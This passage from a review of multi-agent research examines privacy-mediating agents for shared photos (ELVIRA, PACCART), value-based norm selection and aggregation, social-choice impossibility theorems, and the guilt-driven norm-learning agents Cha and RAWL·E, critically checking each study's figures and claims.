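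ELVIRA did much better when participants rated the text they received. It was the only method with a positive average on every question, including whether they understood how the tool worked. But the other methods only announced a conflict and a recommendation, or simply shared the photo. The result shows that people like to receive reasons, but not that they would notice a bad reason or that the explanation made them more willing to accept a decision against them. A longer version, *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), reports two user studies and again emphasises satisfaction with the explained recommendation.

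### PACCART: arguing without revealing too much

A user's reason for objecting to a photo can itself be private. Suppose Bob doesn't want colleagues to see a photo taken at the beach because he told them he was ill that day. If his agent gives the other agents this reason, that may harm him more than the photo would. ELVIRA doesn't protect against this, because its agents share the same knowledge.

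Di Scala and Yolum (2023), in *PACCART*, describe an agent that argues on its user's behalf but tries to reveal little. Two agents take turns attacking each other's arguments, as Jiminy's avatars do, until one of them has nothing left that it can or will say. That agent loses. Three settings control how much it reveals:

- **Scope:** whether it uses one short argument at a time or everything that might help.
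- **Division:** how finely it sorts its information into levels, from harmless to most private.
- **Dedication:** how likely it is to move on to the next, more private level rather than give up.

For example, an agent with four levels and a 75% chance of continuing each time has a 42% chance of being willing to use its most private information (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). If the chance of continuing is 25%, the chance of being willing falls below 2%.

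The designers choose the settings based on how much a user knows and cares about privacy. A user who knows more gets finer levels, and one who cares more gets an agent that gives up sooner. All agents use the shortest argument available.

Di Scala and Yolum tested 80 combinations of settings against one another in 200 artificial disputes. Short arguments helped agents both win and conceal information. The other two settings involved a trade-off between winning and privacy, since agents that revealed more of their private information won more often.

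In a second simulation, the researchers matched the agents to five types of user in realistic proportions. The agents of the users most committed to privacy concealed the most and won the least, while those of the least concerned users concealed the least and won the most. The average of an agent's win rate and concealment rate was between 0.6 and 0.7 for all five types, and the researchers conclude that no type is at a disadvantage. But in this average, concealing more reasons can make up for losing more disputes. A person who cares deeply about privacy and wants a photo kept offline gets the agent most likely to lose the dispute. That person might well prefer to reveal one embarrassing fact to a few agents than to let hundreds of people see the photo.

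In the user study, 105 people read descriptions of the agent and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The basic version averaged 2.86, slightly on the side of distrust. A version that also concealed information, adapted to its user, worked in teams and explained itself averaged 3.47. Participants then rated the basic version again and gave it only 2.36, presumably because they now knew what it lacked. The increase from 2.86 to 3.47 is therefore a better measure of the extra features' effect than the larger gap between 3.47 and 2.36. No participant used the agent or saw it lose an argument, so the ratings reflect only trust in a described agent.

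Trust was lowest among the eight participants most committed to privacy, and for them the improvement was not statistically significant. In follow-up interviews, one of them said that trust would depend on who produced the agent.

### Learning what the others want

*Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind* (Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) draws on a more recent experiment, a game in which 40 people had credits at stake. They photographed themselves imitating emojis, and the software put each picture in a grid with three pictures of other people, like a screenshot of an online meeting. Programs with preset choices played those three people. Each player bid credits for or against sharing the grid, and the side with the larger total won. After bidding, the participants saw the other bids and could change their own.

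Each player completed 16 rounds, for a total of 640. After seeing the other bids, players changed their choice in only 52 rounds, 36 of them from sharing to not sharing. In another 79 rounds, players kept their choice but raised their bid, mostly to keep the picture private. People seem less accommodating here than the concession rules suggest, though the two studies are hard to compare. Players in the game had a limited budget and no friendship to protect, and in many rounds the others already agreed with them.

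Erdogan and colleagues then built agents that imitate these patterns. They give the agents a simple theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe or want. At first, an agent assumes that the others want the same as its own user, and it corrects this estimate as it sees their decisions. The researchers ran each agent against three simple bidders for 1,000 rounds at a time. They counted a privacy violation whenever the group shared a picture that someone wanted to keep private. These are the averages for an agent that ignores the others and for three that learn about them:

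| What the agent does | Rounds violating its user's privacy | Rounds violating someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the others | 190 | 365 |
| Follows the expected majority | 246 | 368 |
| Fights for its user's preference | 106 | 375 |
| Protects everyone's privacy | 110 | 225 |

Only the last strategy clearly helped everyone. The agent that followed the majority exposed its own user more often than the agent that ignored other people, and the agent that promoted its own user's preferences did not help the others. Knowing what others want therefore does not necessarily make an agent treat them better, since it can use that knowledge to outbid them. The measure also counts violations but not cases where the group withholds a picture that everybody wanted to share, so an agent that always opposed sharing would score well.

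### Is the usual concession a fair one?

The concession rules describe how people behave, so they are descriptive norms in the sense introduced earlier. Such and Criado present this match with behaviour as a reason to expect users to accept the mediator's proposals. That is plausible, but people may give way for bad reasons. A junior employee who would rather not appear in the team photo may say nothing because her manager wants to post it. A mediator that correctly predicted her silence would make it easier for the manager to get his way.

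The mediator currently has no information about who the manager is, because it considers only how close each person is to the viewers. Such and Criado want to investigate whether concessions also depend on the relationships between the people in the photo and on their earlier negotiations. If they do, this information would improve the mediator's predictions, but it could also lead the mediator to ask the most of the people who have always conceded most. A mediator that kept count of past concessions could instead propose that someone else give way this time, though its proposals would then match people's usual behaviour less well.

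Starting from ordinary behaviour still has some merit. Many of the concessions are considerate, such as not posting a picture that would embarrass a friend. A designer who ignored them would have to replace them with a theory of fairness that the people in the photo may not share. However, participants were asked whether they would concede or whether they would accept a recommendation, so we don't know whether they thought the outcome was fair to everyone.

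### Should the most restrictive wish always win?

Veto is the simplest alternative, and there is a good case for it. People can post a withheld photo later, but once it's posted they can't make others forget it or be sure of deleting every copy. Veto also doesn't require estimating anyone's feelings, so nobody can lose because an estimate was wrong. It came second in the study of concessions, and in the bidding game most of those who changed sides moved towards privacy.

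The objection to a veto is that the person using it gives up nothing. Such and Criado describe a harmless photo of Alice and Bob in front of a monument. Alice wants her friend Charlie to see it. Bob's policy excludes Charlie because Bob barely knows him, but Bob wouldn't mind if anyone asked. Under a veto, Bob's weak preference would keep Charlie from seeing the photo. Elessar's experiments also provide evidence against always choosing the most restrictive policy, since the worst-off people in the mixed society fared worst under that strategy.

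The mediator only proposes a solution, and the photo stays offline until everyone accepts it, so Alice can still refuse to let Eve see the picture. This gives users something closer to a veto than the concession rules suggest. Such and Criado suggest that users could save effort by having the software accept every proposal automatically, but the formula's result would then be final, and Alice might find out only after Eve had seen the photo. A safer version would automatically accept proposals to exclude a viewer but ask before overriding an objection. Bob would occasionally have to answer a question about Charlie, a small inconvenience for avoiding mistakes that nobody can undo.

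Editing the photo may avoid the choice. Such and Criado mention blurring a person's face if negotiation fails, and ELVIRA can consider an edited version from the start. The others could then share their picture, although a blurred face may spoil it. ELVIRA's user study offered only unedited photos, so it doesn't show how often people would accept this compromise.

### Would people use such an agent?

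These agents save effort only if people trust them enough not to check every decision. The ratings for PACCART suggest cautious interest at best, and the people most concerned about privacy were the least interested. ELVIRA's recommendations were somewhat more acceptable than letting the uploader decide, but people may react differently when a real photo of them has reached the wrong person.

The agents also depend on users to state what they want. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, point out that many people never change the default settings on social networks and accept privacy notices without reading them. A mediator that treats a strict policy as a sign of strong feelings would then mistake an unchanged default for a strong preference. Serramia and colleagues propose predicting a person's missing preferences from those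 of similar users. This would reduce the effort for users, but the agent would then negotiate based on a guess about what its own user wants, as well as an estimate of what that user would concede.

Another approach is for the agent to recognise when it doesn't know. The University of Edinburgh's *Nadin Kökciyan and collaborator propose personal privacy assistants* describes PAS, an assistant that makes clear-cut decisions itself and hands ambiguous ones back to its user. It was designed for one person's devices, but the idea suits Alice's case, where a willingness of 0.55 is a weak reason for showing Eve the photo.

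Finally, a mediator has to know who is in a photo before it can ask them anything. Such and Criado don't address this problem, but they cite a face-recognition method from Facebook's researchers that was correct 97.35% of the time. The network would have to identify everyone in every photo to protect them from unwanted viewers, and some of them may consider this more intrusive than the post itself. People without an account can't state a policy, and the only protection Such and Criado suggest for them is to blur their faces in advance.

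## Choosing norms for a community whose members hold different values

A photo mediator has to find a compromise every time someone posts a picture. A community can instead settle such conflicts in advance by choosing norms that apply to everyone, so that each agent only has to follow them. The choice is difficult when there are many proposals, because some contradict one another, others overlap, and they serve different values. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) discusses Madrid's participation website, which then hosted more than two thousand proposals from residents.

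*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that chooses norms. A policy maker supplies a list of candidate norms, the relations between them, a ranking of values, and numbers for how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. The program returns the set of compatible norms that best supports the values as ranked.

### Which norms can stand together

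Their example is border control at an airport, with five candidate norms:

1. All passengers may cross the border without doing anything else.
2. All passengers must register their passports.
3. All passengers must fill in a form.
4. Local passengers must fill in a form.
5. Visitors must fill in a form.

Norm 1 is incompatible with norms 2 and 3. Norms 2 and 3 are substitutes, because the authorities learn who is crossing under either one. Norm 3 generalises norms 4 and 5. The program may not choose two norms that are related in any of these ways, and it may not choose norms 4 and 5 together, since they add up to norm 3. If every norm counts equally, the best choice is one of norms 1 and 2 plus one of norms 4 and 5.

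Norms 1 and 4 are an odd pair, because together they let every passenger cross without doing anything else and also oblige locals to fill in a form. The program accepts the pair because the list marks norm 3 as incompatible with norm 1 but does not include norm 4. This program needs a person to list every conflict, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues' program works out conflicts from the terms of the norms.

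Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that finding the best compatible set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, standard optimisation software works well. In tests with 5,000 artificial norms, Serramia and colleagues report median solving times of 191 to 227 seconds once they included values. A French website for public consultations on new laws had collected 1,411 proposals by November 2017, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, and finding a source for the numbers is a harder problem.

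### From a ranking to a score

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, define these numbers more carefully. For each value, doing an action gets one score between −1 and 1, and not doing it gets another. An obligation to act promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the policy maker chooses the fraction.

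The program then turns the ranking into weights. The lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and each higher one gets 1 plus the sum of all the weights below it, so three values get 1, 2 and 4. To find a norm's total, the program multiplies how much the norm promotes each value by that value's weight, then adds the results. A set's total is the sum of its norms' totals.

In one example, agents walking to a destination find garbage in their way. Cleaning it up scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. No two of the three candidate norms can stand together, so the program chooses at most one:

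| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total, civility first | Total, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up garbage in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Must clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| May kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With civility first, agents must clean up what blocks their way. If the ranking is reversed, they may kick it aside.

The first result, however, depends on the weights as well as the ranking. If civility had a weight of 1.2 instead of 2, it would still rank first, but all three totals would be negative and the program would choose no norm. The program chooses the obligation only if civility weighs more than 1.25 times as much as timeliness, and nobody who ranked the two values said that it does.

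In the 2018 version, each value's weight is the sum of the weights immediately below it plus a random number between 0 and 1, and the program chooses randomly between values that the community ranks equally. Serramia and colleagues use this randomness to avoid ties. But if the garbage example used such weights and every random number were equally likely, about one run in eight would end without a norm. A community might accept a random choice between two equally good sets of rules, but it would probably object if chance decided whether there was a rule.

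The border example has a related problem. Its society ranks free movement above safety, and the published answer is norm 1 together with norm 4 or 5. That answer follows only if the program ignores how norms demote values. The form obstructs free movement as much as it promotes safety, so norm 1 alone does better when demotion is counted.

### Four norms in three countries

Serramia and colleagues apply the 2023 method to real data from the European Values Study, a survey repeated every nine years. Two of the four candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and the other two permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. The two values are religion and permissiveness.

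The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call it important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the share who don't. To measure how strongly each value supports or opposes adoption, the researchers average each group's responses to the statement that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. For divorce, they use a question about whether it can be justified. They rescale all answers to run from −1 to 1.

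| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| **Total for permitting adoption** | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
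| **Total for permitting divorce** | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

For Sweden, the total for permitting adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The total for prohibiting an action is the total for permitting it with the sign reversed. The program therefore permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania.

If the two Czech weights were swapped, so that religion ranked first, the total for permitting adoption would fall to −0.04 and the total for permitting divorce to 0.08. The program would then prohibit adoption but still permit divorce. In Sweden and Albania, the same swap would change nothing, because both values lead to the same judgement of each action. The ranking matters only when the values conflict over an action, and in these data the countries differ more in how they interpret a value than in how they rank it. For example, religious Swedes judged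 both actions more favourably than non-religious Albanians did.

The case is less informative about values than it looks. The weights are the two groups' shares of the respondents and the judgements are the groups' average answers, so multiplying and adding them gives the average answer of all respondents. An ordinary opinion poll would have produced the same recommendations without mentioning religion or permissiveness. Also, the survey question about adoption concerns how good people are as parents, not what the law should allow.

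Serramia and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that their method is utilitarian. A couple who want to adopt have no more influence on the total than someone the norm will never affect.

The method's rating of a norm is also based on what people think of the action, and leaves out what happens after the norm takes effect. Barez and Torr instead measure the average change in how well the world satisfies a value as people act under the norm. In their example, a self-driving car that always drives slowly stays safe and scores 0 for safety, while one that drives fast when it is safe to do so scores about −0.22, because driving fast sometimes leads to an accident. Their measure requires a forecast of what people will do under each norm, which is hard to make for a law on divorce.

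### One value system from many

The norm-selection program takes a community's value system as given, though its members may hold different ones. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) look for the value system closest to everybody's. They first aggregate people's views of how well each action fits each value, and then people's rankings of the values. The first step is needed because showing respect at a funeral, for example, may mean wearing black in one culture and white in another.

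Suppose each person i gives a value the weight R_i and has a social influence w_i. The consensus weight R_S is the number that minimises

U = [Σ w_i × |R_i − R_S|^p]^(1/p)

where the sum runs over all people. If there are several values, it runs over those as well. Statisticians call this an ℓp-regression. The number p, which is at least 1, determines how much large disagreements count compared with small ones.

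Take three users with equal influence who give privacy weights of 0, 0 and 1, and call the consensus x:

- **p = 1:** The total disagreement is x + x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0. The result is the median, so the third user has no effect.
- **p = 2:** The sum of squares is 2x² + (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 1/3. The result is the average.
- **p = ∞:** Only the largest disagreement counts. It is either x or 1 − x, whichever is greater, and it is smallest at x = 1/2.

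Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, after Rawls. The second is maximin applied to disagreement. The utilitarian label fits only if people's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to their distance from the consensus. If it grew with the square of the distance, the average would minimise total dissatisfaction, and the label would fit p = 2 instead.

At p = ∞, the result no longer depends on how many users hold a position or how much influence they have, so a thousand users at 0 and one at 1 still produce 1/2. With several values, the formula depends only on the largest disagreement that anyone has on a single point, so it shares the weakness of Elessar's R.

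*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of p with 25 invented people who judge two issues. Most of them form a cluster, and a few are far from it. At p = 1 the consensus is in the middle of the cluster, and it moves towards the outliers as p grows.

They then use two real data sets, the European Values Study and a Dutch municipality's 2020 consultation of its residents about energy policy. Policy makers and a panel of 45 citizens had drawn up six options for the consultation, and each participant divided 100 points among them. In both cases, the consensus depends on the choice of p. The researchers also calculate how far the majority has to move to accommodate the minority, so that a decision-maker can see this before choosing.

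The figures for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic show that this choice can decide a norm. Suppose the three countries needed a common rule on adoption and had equal influence. Applying the formula to each number separately gives:

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
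| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Total for permitting adoption** | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The common rule permits adoption at p = 1 and prohibits it at p = 2 and p = ∞. The two higher settings give more weight to Albania, the outlier among the three countries, and produce a stricter rule for couples who want to adopt, a minority in all three. Whether a high p protects minorities therefore depends on whose disagreement the formula includes, and here it includes only the countries' disagreement, not the couples'.

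### Finding out what people value

Aggregation requires every member's value system as input. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues summarise in three steps: identifying the values that matter in a setting, estimating each person's preferences among them, and aggregating the results.

A survey is the most direct way to estimate preferences, but people don't always answer carefully. Serramia and colleagues describe someone who objects to sharing data with outside developers but wants to use a developer's program on a smart speaker. When the speaker asks for permission, this person says yes without thinking, and the speaker wrongly records that they approve of sharing their data. As an alternative, Serramia and colleagues predict a user's preference by averaging the preferences of people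 who agree with the user on the questions both have answered.

This method works best for people with ordinary views. It always uses a minimum number of the most similar users, even if none of them is very similar. The aggregation may therefore count other people's opinions as those of a person with unusual preferences, which makes the community look more united than it is.

Written explanations can add information that a choice leaves out. Two residents may both give their points to wind turbines, one to protect the climate and the other to lower the electricity bill. If they also write down their reasons, a program can look for the values behind their choices. But such programs often need people to check or guide them, which limits how many participants a study can handle.

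Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to avoid much of that work by having programs learn from behaviour. The programs start with a list of value names. They learn a grounding for each value, which measures how far a situation or action serves it, and the weight each agent gives each value. They learn these from demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, and from comparisons, in which someone says which of two courses of action is better.

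The researchers test this in two simulations. One is a firefighting scenario in which it is especially hard to learn what the values mean. In the other, drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the difficulty is that the values are correlated. For example, if the quickest road usually also burns the least fuel, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether they care more about saving time or fuel. Both simulations have a limited set of situations and actions, so they are much simpler than a real fire or city.

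Standard methods of learning from demonstrations also assume that the demonstrator always chooses the best course by their own values. If Harold posts a photo in haste and regrets it, a program using these methods would infer that he cares little about privacy. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because people can judge two courses of action calmly, but somebody has to supply the judgements.

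Finally, the weights are linear, so a gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that linear weights may fail to capture what people intend. Suppose one option scores 10 for privacy and 0 for pleasure, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. Many people would choose the third, but no linear weights can explain that choice, because one of the other two always has a higher total. Vamplew and colleagues add that most multi-objective learning algorithms work efficiently with only two to four objectives, while Schwartz's theory has ten basic values.

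### Two impossibility theorems

Even perfect information about everyone's values would leave a problem. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several people's rankings into one. If there are at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete ranking without circles.
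- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Whether the result ranks A above B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

With two options, majority voting among an odd number of people meets them all. The survey case has only two values, so it avoids the theorem. A third value is enough to cause trouble. Suppose three users rank their values as follows:

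| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | privacy | safety | pleasure |
| 2 | safety | pleasure | privacy |
| 3 | pleasure | privacy | safety |

Two of the three people prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to pleasure, and two prefer pleasure to privacy. Lera-Leri and colleagues let people express a ranking as pairwise comparisons, with 1 for the preferred value and 0 for the other. At p = 1, the formula gives the majority's preference for each pair, which produces a circle. At p = 2, it gives the first value of each pair 2/3, and the circle remains. At p = ∞, it gives a tie whenever even one person dissents. Serramia and colleagues' program could not turn the circle into weights, because no value ranks lowest.

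Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when people give each value a numerical weight and the weights are comparable between people. The average weights then rank privacy, safety and pleasure without a cycle. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if each person's numbers are on a private scale that nobody can compare with another's. Giving every Dutch resident 100 points puts the numbers on one scale but, as with Elessar's ratings, doesn't by itself make them comparable.

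A second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, concerns honesty under rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win, people may hold any ranking, and the rule leaves nothing to chance, then either one person always decides the outcome or someone can sometimes do better by reporting a false ranking. Using numerical weights does not generally solve this problem, because Gibbard's version covers procedures in which people submit numbers or anything else.

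There is an escape if people's preferences have a simpler shape. Suppose each user wants the consensus weight for privacy to be as close as possible to their own. Two users want 0 and the third wants 0.6:

| | Third user reports 0.6 | Third user reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| p = ∞ | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At p = 2 and p = ∞, the third user can bring the result closer to 0.6 by exaggerating. At p = 1, exaggeration has no effect, because the median depends only on which side of it each person's position falls. Using p = 1 therefore gives nobody a reason to lie, but it also ignores a lone dissenter, whose position does affect the result at p = 2 and p = ∞.

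The median can also fail when users divide a fixed budget of weight among several values. If three users each give all their weight to a different value, the median weight of every value is 0, so the consensus treats none of them as important. Users may care more about the resulting norms than about the weights themselves, which gives them a reason to report whatever weights will produce the norm they want.

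### How defenders of aggregation reply

Neither theorem implies that all rules are equally bad. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose their formula partly because earlier research had examined its properties, which include anonymity (exchanging two people's answers doesn't change the result), neutrality (the names of the values make no difference) and monotonicity (more support for a value never counts against it). They leave the choice of p to the decision-maker, who has to defend it openly. This is a reasonable reply to Arrow, since a community can decide which condition it is prepared to give up. But it doesn't solve the problem of misreporting, because a rule can have all three properties and still reward exaggeration.

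Other rules fall between the extremes. Vamplew and colleagues mention the generalised Gini function, which adds up everyone's utilities but gives the most weight to the worst-off person, the next most to the second worst-off, and so on. Another rule, Nash social welfare, multiplies the utilities and takes a root of the product. For Frank and Harold, the product is 9 × 1 = 9 for the public post and 4 × 4 = 16 for the private message, so the private message wins. Multiplying all of Harold's utilities by ten would not change this result, although it reversed the result under both the utilitarian rule and maximin. But adding ten to them would change it, so people must still agree on what counts as zero.

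Others want to aggregate much less. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, keep only the part they think survives the impossibility results, which is that a system should not choose an option if there is another that every stakeholder prefers and every relevant authority permits. Hardly anybody could object to this requirement, but it settles very few disputes. For example, it does not resolve the question of adoption in the Czech Republic, where people disagree.

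A community can also avoid some conflicts by letting different groups keep different norms. Sweden and Albania don't need the same law on divorce, and two households can set their smart speakers differently. But passengers crossing the border at an airport need a common rule, so someone has to decide whether they fill in a form.

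## Cha and RAWL·E: agents that learn to give way

Norms can also spread among agents without a designer imposing them, a process called norm emergence. Drivers at an unmarked junction, for example, may get used to letting the busier road go first. Two systems, Cha and RAWL·E, let agents learn norms this way. They also try to make the results fair by giving each agent an extra reason to help those who are doing badly.

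### When has a norm emerged?

In Cha, Mashayekhi and colleagues' framework, each agent starts with a neutral rule that leaves it free to act or not in a given situation. As the agent gains experience, the rule strengthens towards an obligation or a prohibition, and a norm emerges when the rule becomes either one. The researchers consider the population settled once the norms' utilities converge to within 0.001.

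RAWL·E instead identifies norms by the share of agents that have adopted a behaviour. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri set the threshold at 90%, a figure they take from earlier research. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* also uses 90%, while *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), which simulates characters that run on language models, requires only a significant majority. RAWL·E's simulated societies have four agents, and three out of four is only 75%, so a behaviour becomes a norm there only if all four adopt it.

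Both tests are weaker than Singh's definition of a norm, which includes a second party who can object to a violation. A Cha driver learns not to enter the junction because entering has led to bad outcomes, and it doesn't owe this restraint to anyone. Counting how many agents behave a certain way also can't distinguish a behaviour they expect of one another from a habit that suits them all.

### How drivers learn who goes first

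Mashayekhi and colleagues test Cha on a simulated junction where cars arrive from four directions and move one cell per tick, the simulation's unit of time. Two cars are in conflict when both are about to enter the same cell in the middle. Each then either goes or stops, with these payoffs:

| | The other car goes | The other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | −6 (collision) | 5 |
| **This car stops** | minus its waiting cost | minus its waiting cost |

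The agent in each car repeats four phases:

1. **Generation:** It looks at the cells to its left, in front and to its right. If it foresees a conflict and has no rule for the situation, it creates a neutral one.
2. **Reasoning:** It either follows its rule or acts at random to see what happens. The chance of acting at random is e^(−0.05m), where m is how often it has met this situation. This is 100% at first, about 50% after 14 meetings and 5% after 60.
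3. **Updating:** It sees what the other car did, receives its payoff and adjusts its estimate of what the action is worth, using the learning rule from the first section with α at 0.2. It keeps one estimate for following the rule and another for breaking it, and the higher one determines whether the rule becomes an obligation or a prohibition.
4. **Sharing:** It passes its estimates on to new cars travelling in the same direction.

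A typical rule forbids a car to go when it sees an eastbound car in the cell to its left. Sharing experience matters because each car soon leaves the junction, and its experience would otherwise be lost. New agents in Cha receive this experience as ready-made numbers. Learning by watching others seems to be harder, at least for agents that run on language models. In *NormGym* (2026), such agents learned unfamiliar norms only from their own violations, not from other agents' behaviour.

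When both roads had equal traffic, north–south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs, and east–west cars in the other 492. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, the east–west cars learned to stop, which keeps the average delay low. Collisions fell sharply after about 20,000 ticks, and the norms had settled by 25,000. The researchers then moved the heavier traffic to the other road, and the cars learned the opposite norm in about 6,000 ticks.

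Real cars could not learn this way, because the agents find out which norm works partly by crashing. The cars would have to train in a simulation, and the quality of the norm would be limited by how realistic the simulated traffic was.

### Guilt at the junction

The norm that keeps the average delay low is hard on the quieter road, where a car may have to wait for a long stream of others. Mashayekhi and colleagues deal with this by giving agents a form of guilt. They adapt it from inequity aversion, a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people often reject unequal outcomes even at a cost to themselves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give the formula as:

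U_i = r_i − [α / (N − 1)] × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is what person i receives, N is the number of people, and both sums run over everyone else. α (not the learning rate above) sets how much i minds having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. β sets how much i minds having more, which they call guilt. Suppose two people receive 10 and 4, and both have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The gap is 6, so the richer person's utility is 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5 and the poorer person's is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.

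Cha keeps the guilt and drops the envy. It compares what two drivers have lost by waiting instead of what they have received, and it ignores small differences:

guilt = −β × max(f_j − f_i − c, 0)

Here f_i is the waiting cost of the driver who has priority, f_j is the other driver's waiting cost, and c is the gap between them that the first driver tolerates. Suppose f_i is 3, f_j is 12, c is 4 and β is 0.5. The gap of 9 exceeds the tolerated gap by 5, so the guilt is −2.5.

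Each time the agent meets a driver who has waited that much longer, it adds this −2.5 to its utility for going first. If that utility starts at 6 and yielding has a utility of 2, the utility of going first drops to 3.5 after one encounter and to 1 after two. Yielding then has the higher utility, so the agent gives way at the third encounter.

Under the published algorithm, β determines only how soon an agent learns to yield. With a β of 0.25, the driver in this example would need four encounters instead of two, but would then behave the same. The tolerated gap, c, determines who benefits. An agent that has learned to yield does so whenever the gap exceeds c, and otherwise takes its priority. Two drivers that have learned to yield can't keep yielding to each other, because only the one who has waited less can feel guilty.

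The costs of 3 and 12 are illustrative. In the simulation, a wait of d ticks costs d^1.1, up to a maximum of 6. If the driver with priority has not waited, its guilt begins once the other has waited four ticks, which costs about 4.6. Because of the cap, guilt can never exceed 1 per encounter, and the agent treats waits of six and sixty ticks as equally bad.

### Shorter waits for a few drivers

The researchers switched guilt on only after the norms had settled, because otherwise the system might never have stabilised. They did so at tick 40,000, with 30% more traffic on the north–south road, and by about tick 51,000 the southbound cars had learned to yield. The number of cars with long delays changed as follows:

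| Delay | Without guilt | With guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ticks | 1,917 | 2,117 |
| 5 ticks | 948 | 973 |
| 6 ticks | 650 | 425 |
| **All three** | 3,515 | 3,515 |

The number of cars that waited six ticks fell by 225, or 35%. This helped those drivers but improved the junction as a whole only slightly, since at most one car in a hundred waited more than three ticks even without guilt.

Mashayekhi and colleagues conclude that guilt promotes maximin, but strictly speaking, maximin ranks the societies with and without guilt equally, because the longest delay is six ticks in both. Guilt only reduced the number of drivers delayed that long. A stricter version of the rule, which compares the next-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, would favour the society with guilt.

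They also conclude that guilt reduced the average delay, but they calculate this from the cars in the table, whose delays add up to 425 fewer ticks. This sum excludes cars that waited fewer than four ticks in total. The cars that yielded must have waited longer than before, and many of them were probably excluded.

The results also show how maximin differs from equality. Inequality rose among the 0.1% of cars with the longest delays, because they all waited six ticks without guilt, while some waited only five with it. A designer who wanted equal delays within this group would have to consider this a worse result.

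The researchers then compared Cha with two other ways of running the junction. One was Silk, an earlier system in which a central program recommends norms and agents accept or reject them. The other was a set of sensor-controlled traffic lights that stay green as long as cars keep arriving.

| | Cha | Silk | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time (ticks) | 19.98 | 22.65 | 24.53 |
| Mean delay (ticks) | 0.98 | 3.65 | 5.53 |

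Cha's travel times were 11.8% shorter than Silk's and 18.6% shorter than those under the lights. The researchers attribute this to the prosocial approach, but the comparison doesn't include Cha without guilt. Since guilt affected so few long delays, most of the gain probably comes from letting cars learn when to go. The lights are also a weak baseline because they have no maximum green time, so steady traffic on one road can hold up the other indefinitely.

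### RAWL·E: a reward for raising the lowest well-being

Inequity aversion describes how people behave. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri object to basing an agent's ethics on such descriptions, because people acting a certain way doesn't make it right. They start instead from the principle of maximin.

A RAWL·E agent learns from rewards while recording its behaviour as if-then rules, such as "if I have no berries, move". It calculates each rule's fitness by multiplying the number of times it has used the rule by the reward, with a discount for age. It regularly discards the least fit rules if it has too many. A separate ethics module compares the lowest well-being of any agent before and after each action. If the action raised the minimum, the module adds 0.4 to the agent's reward.

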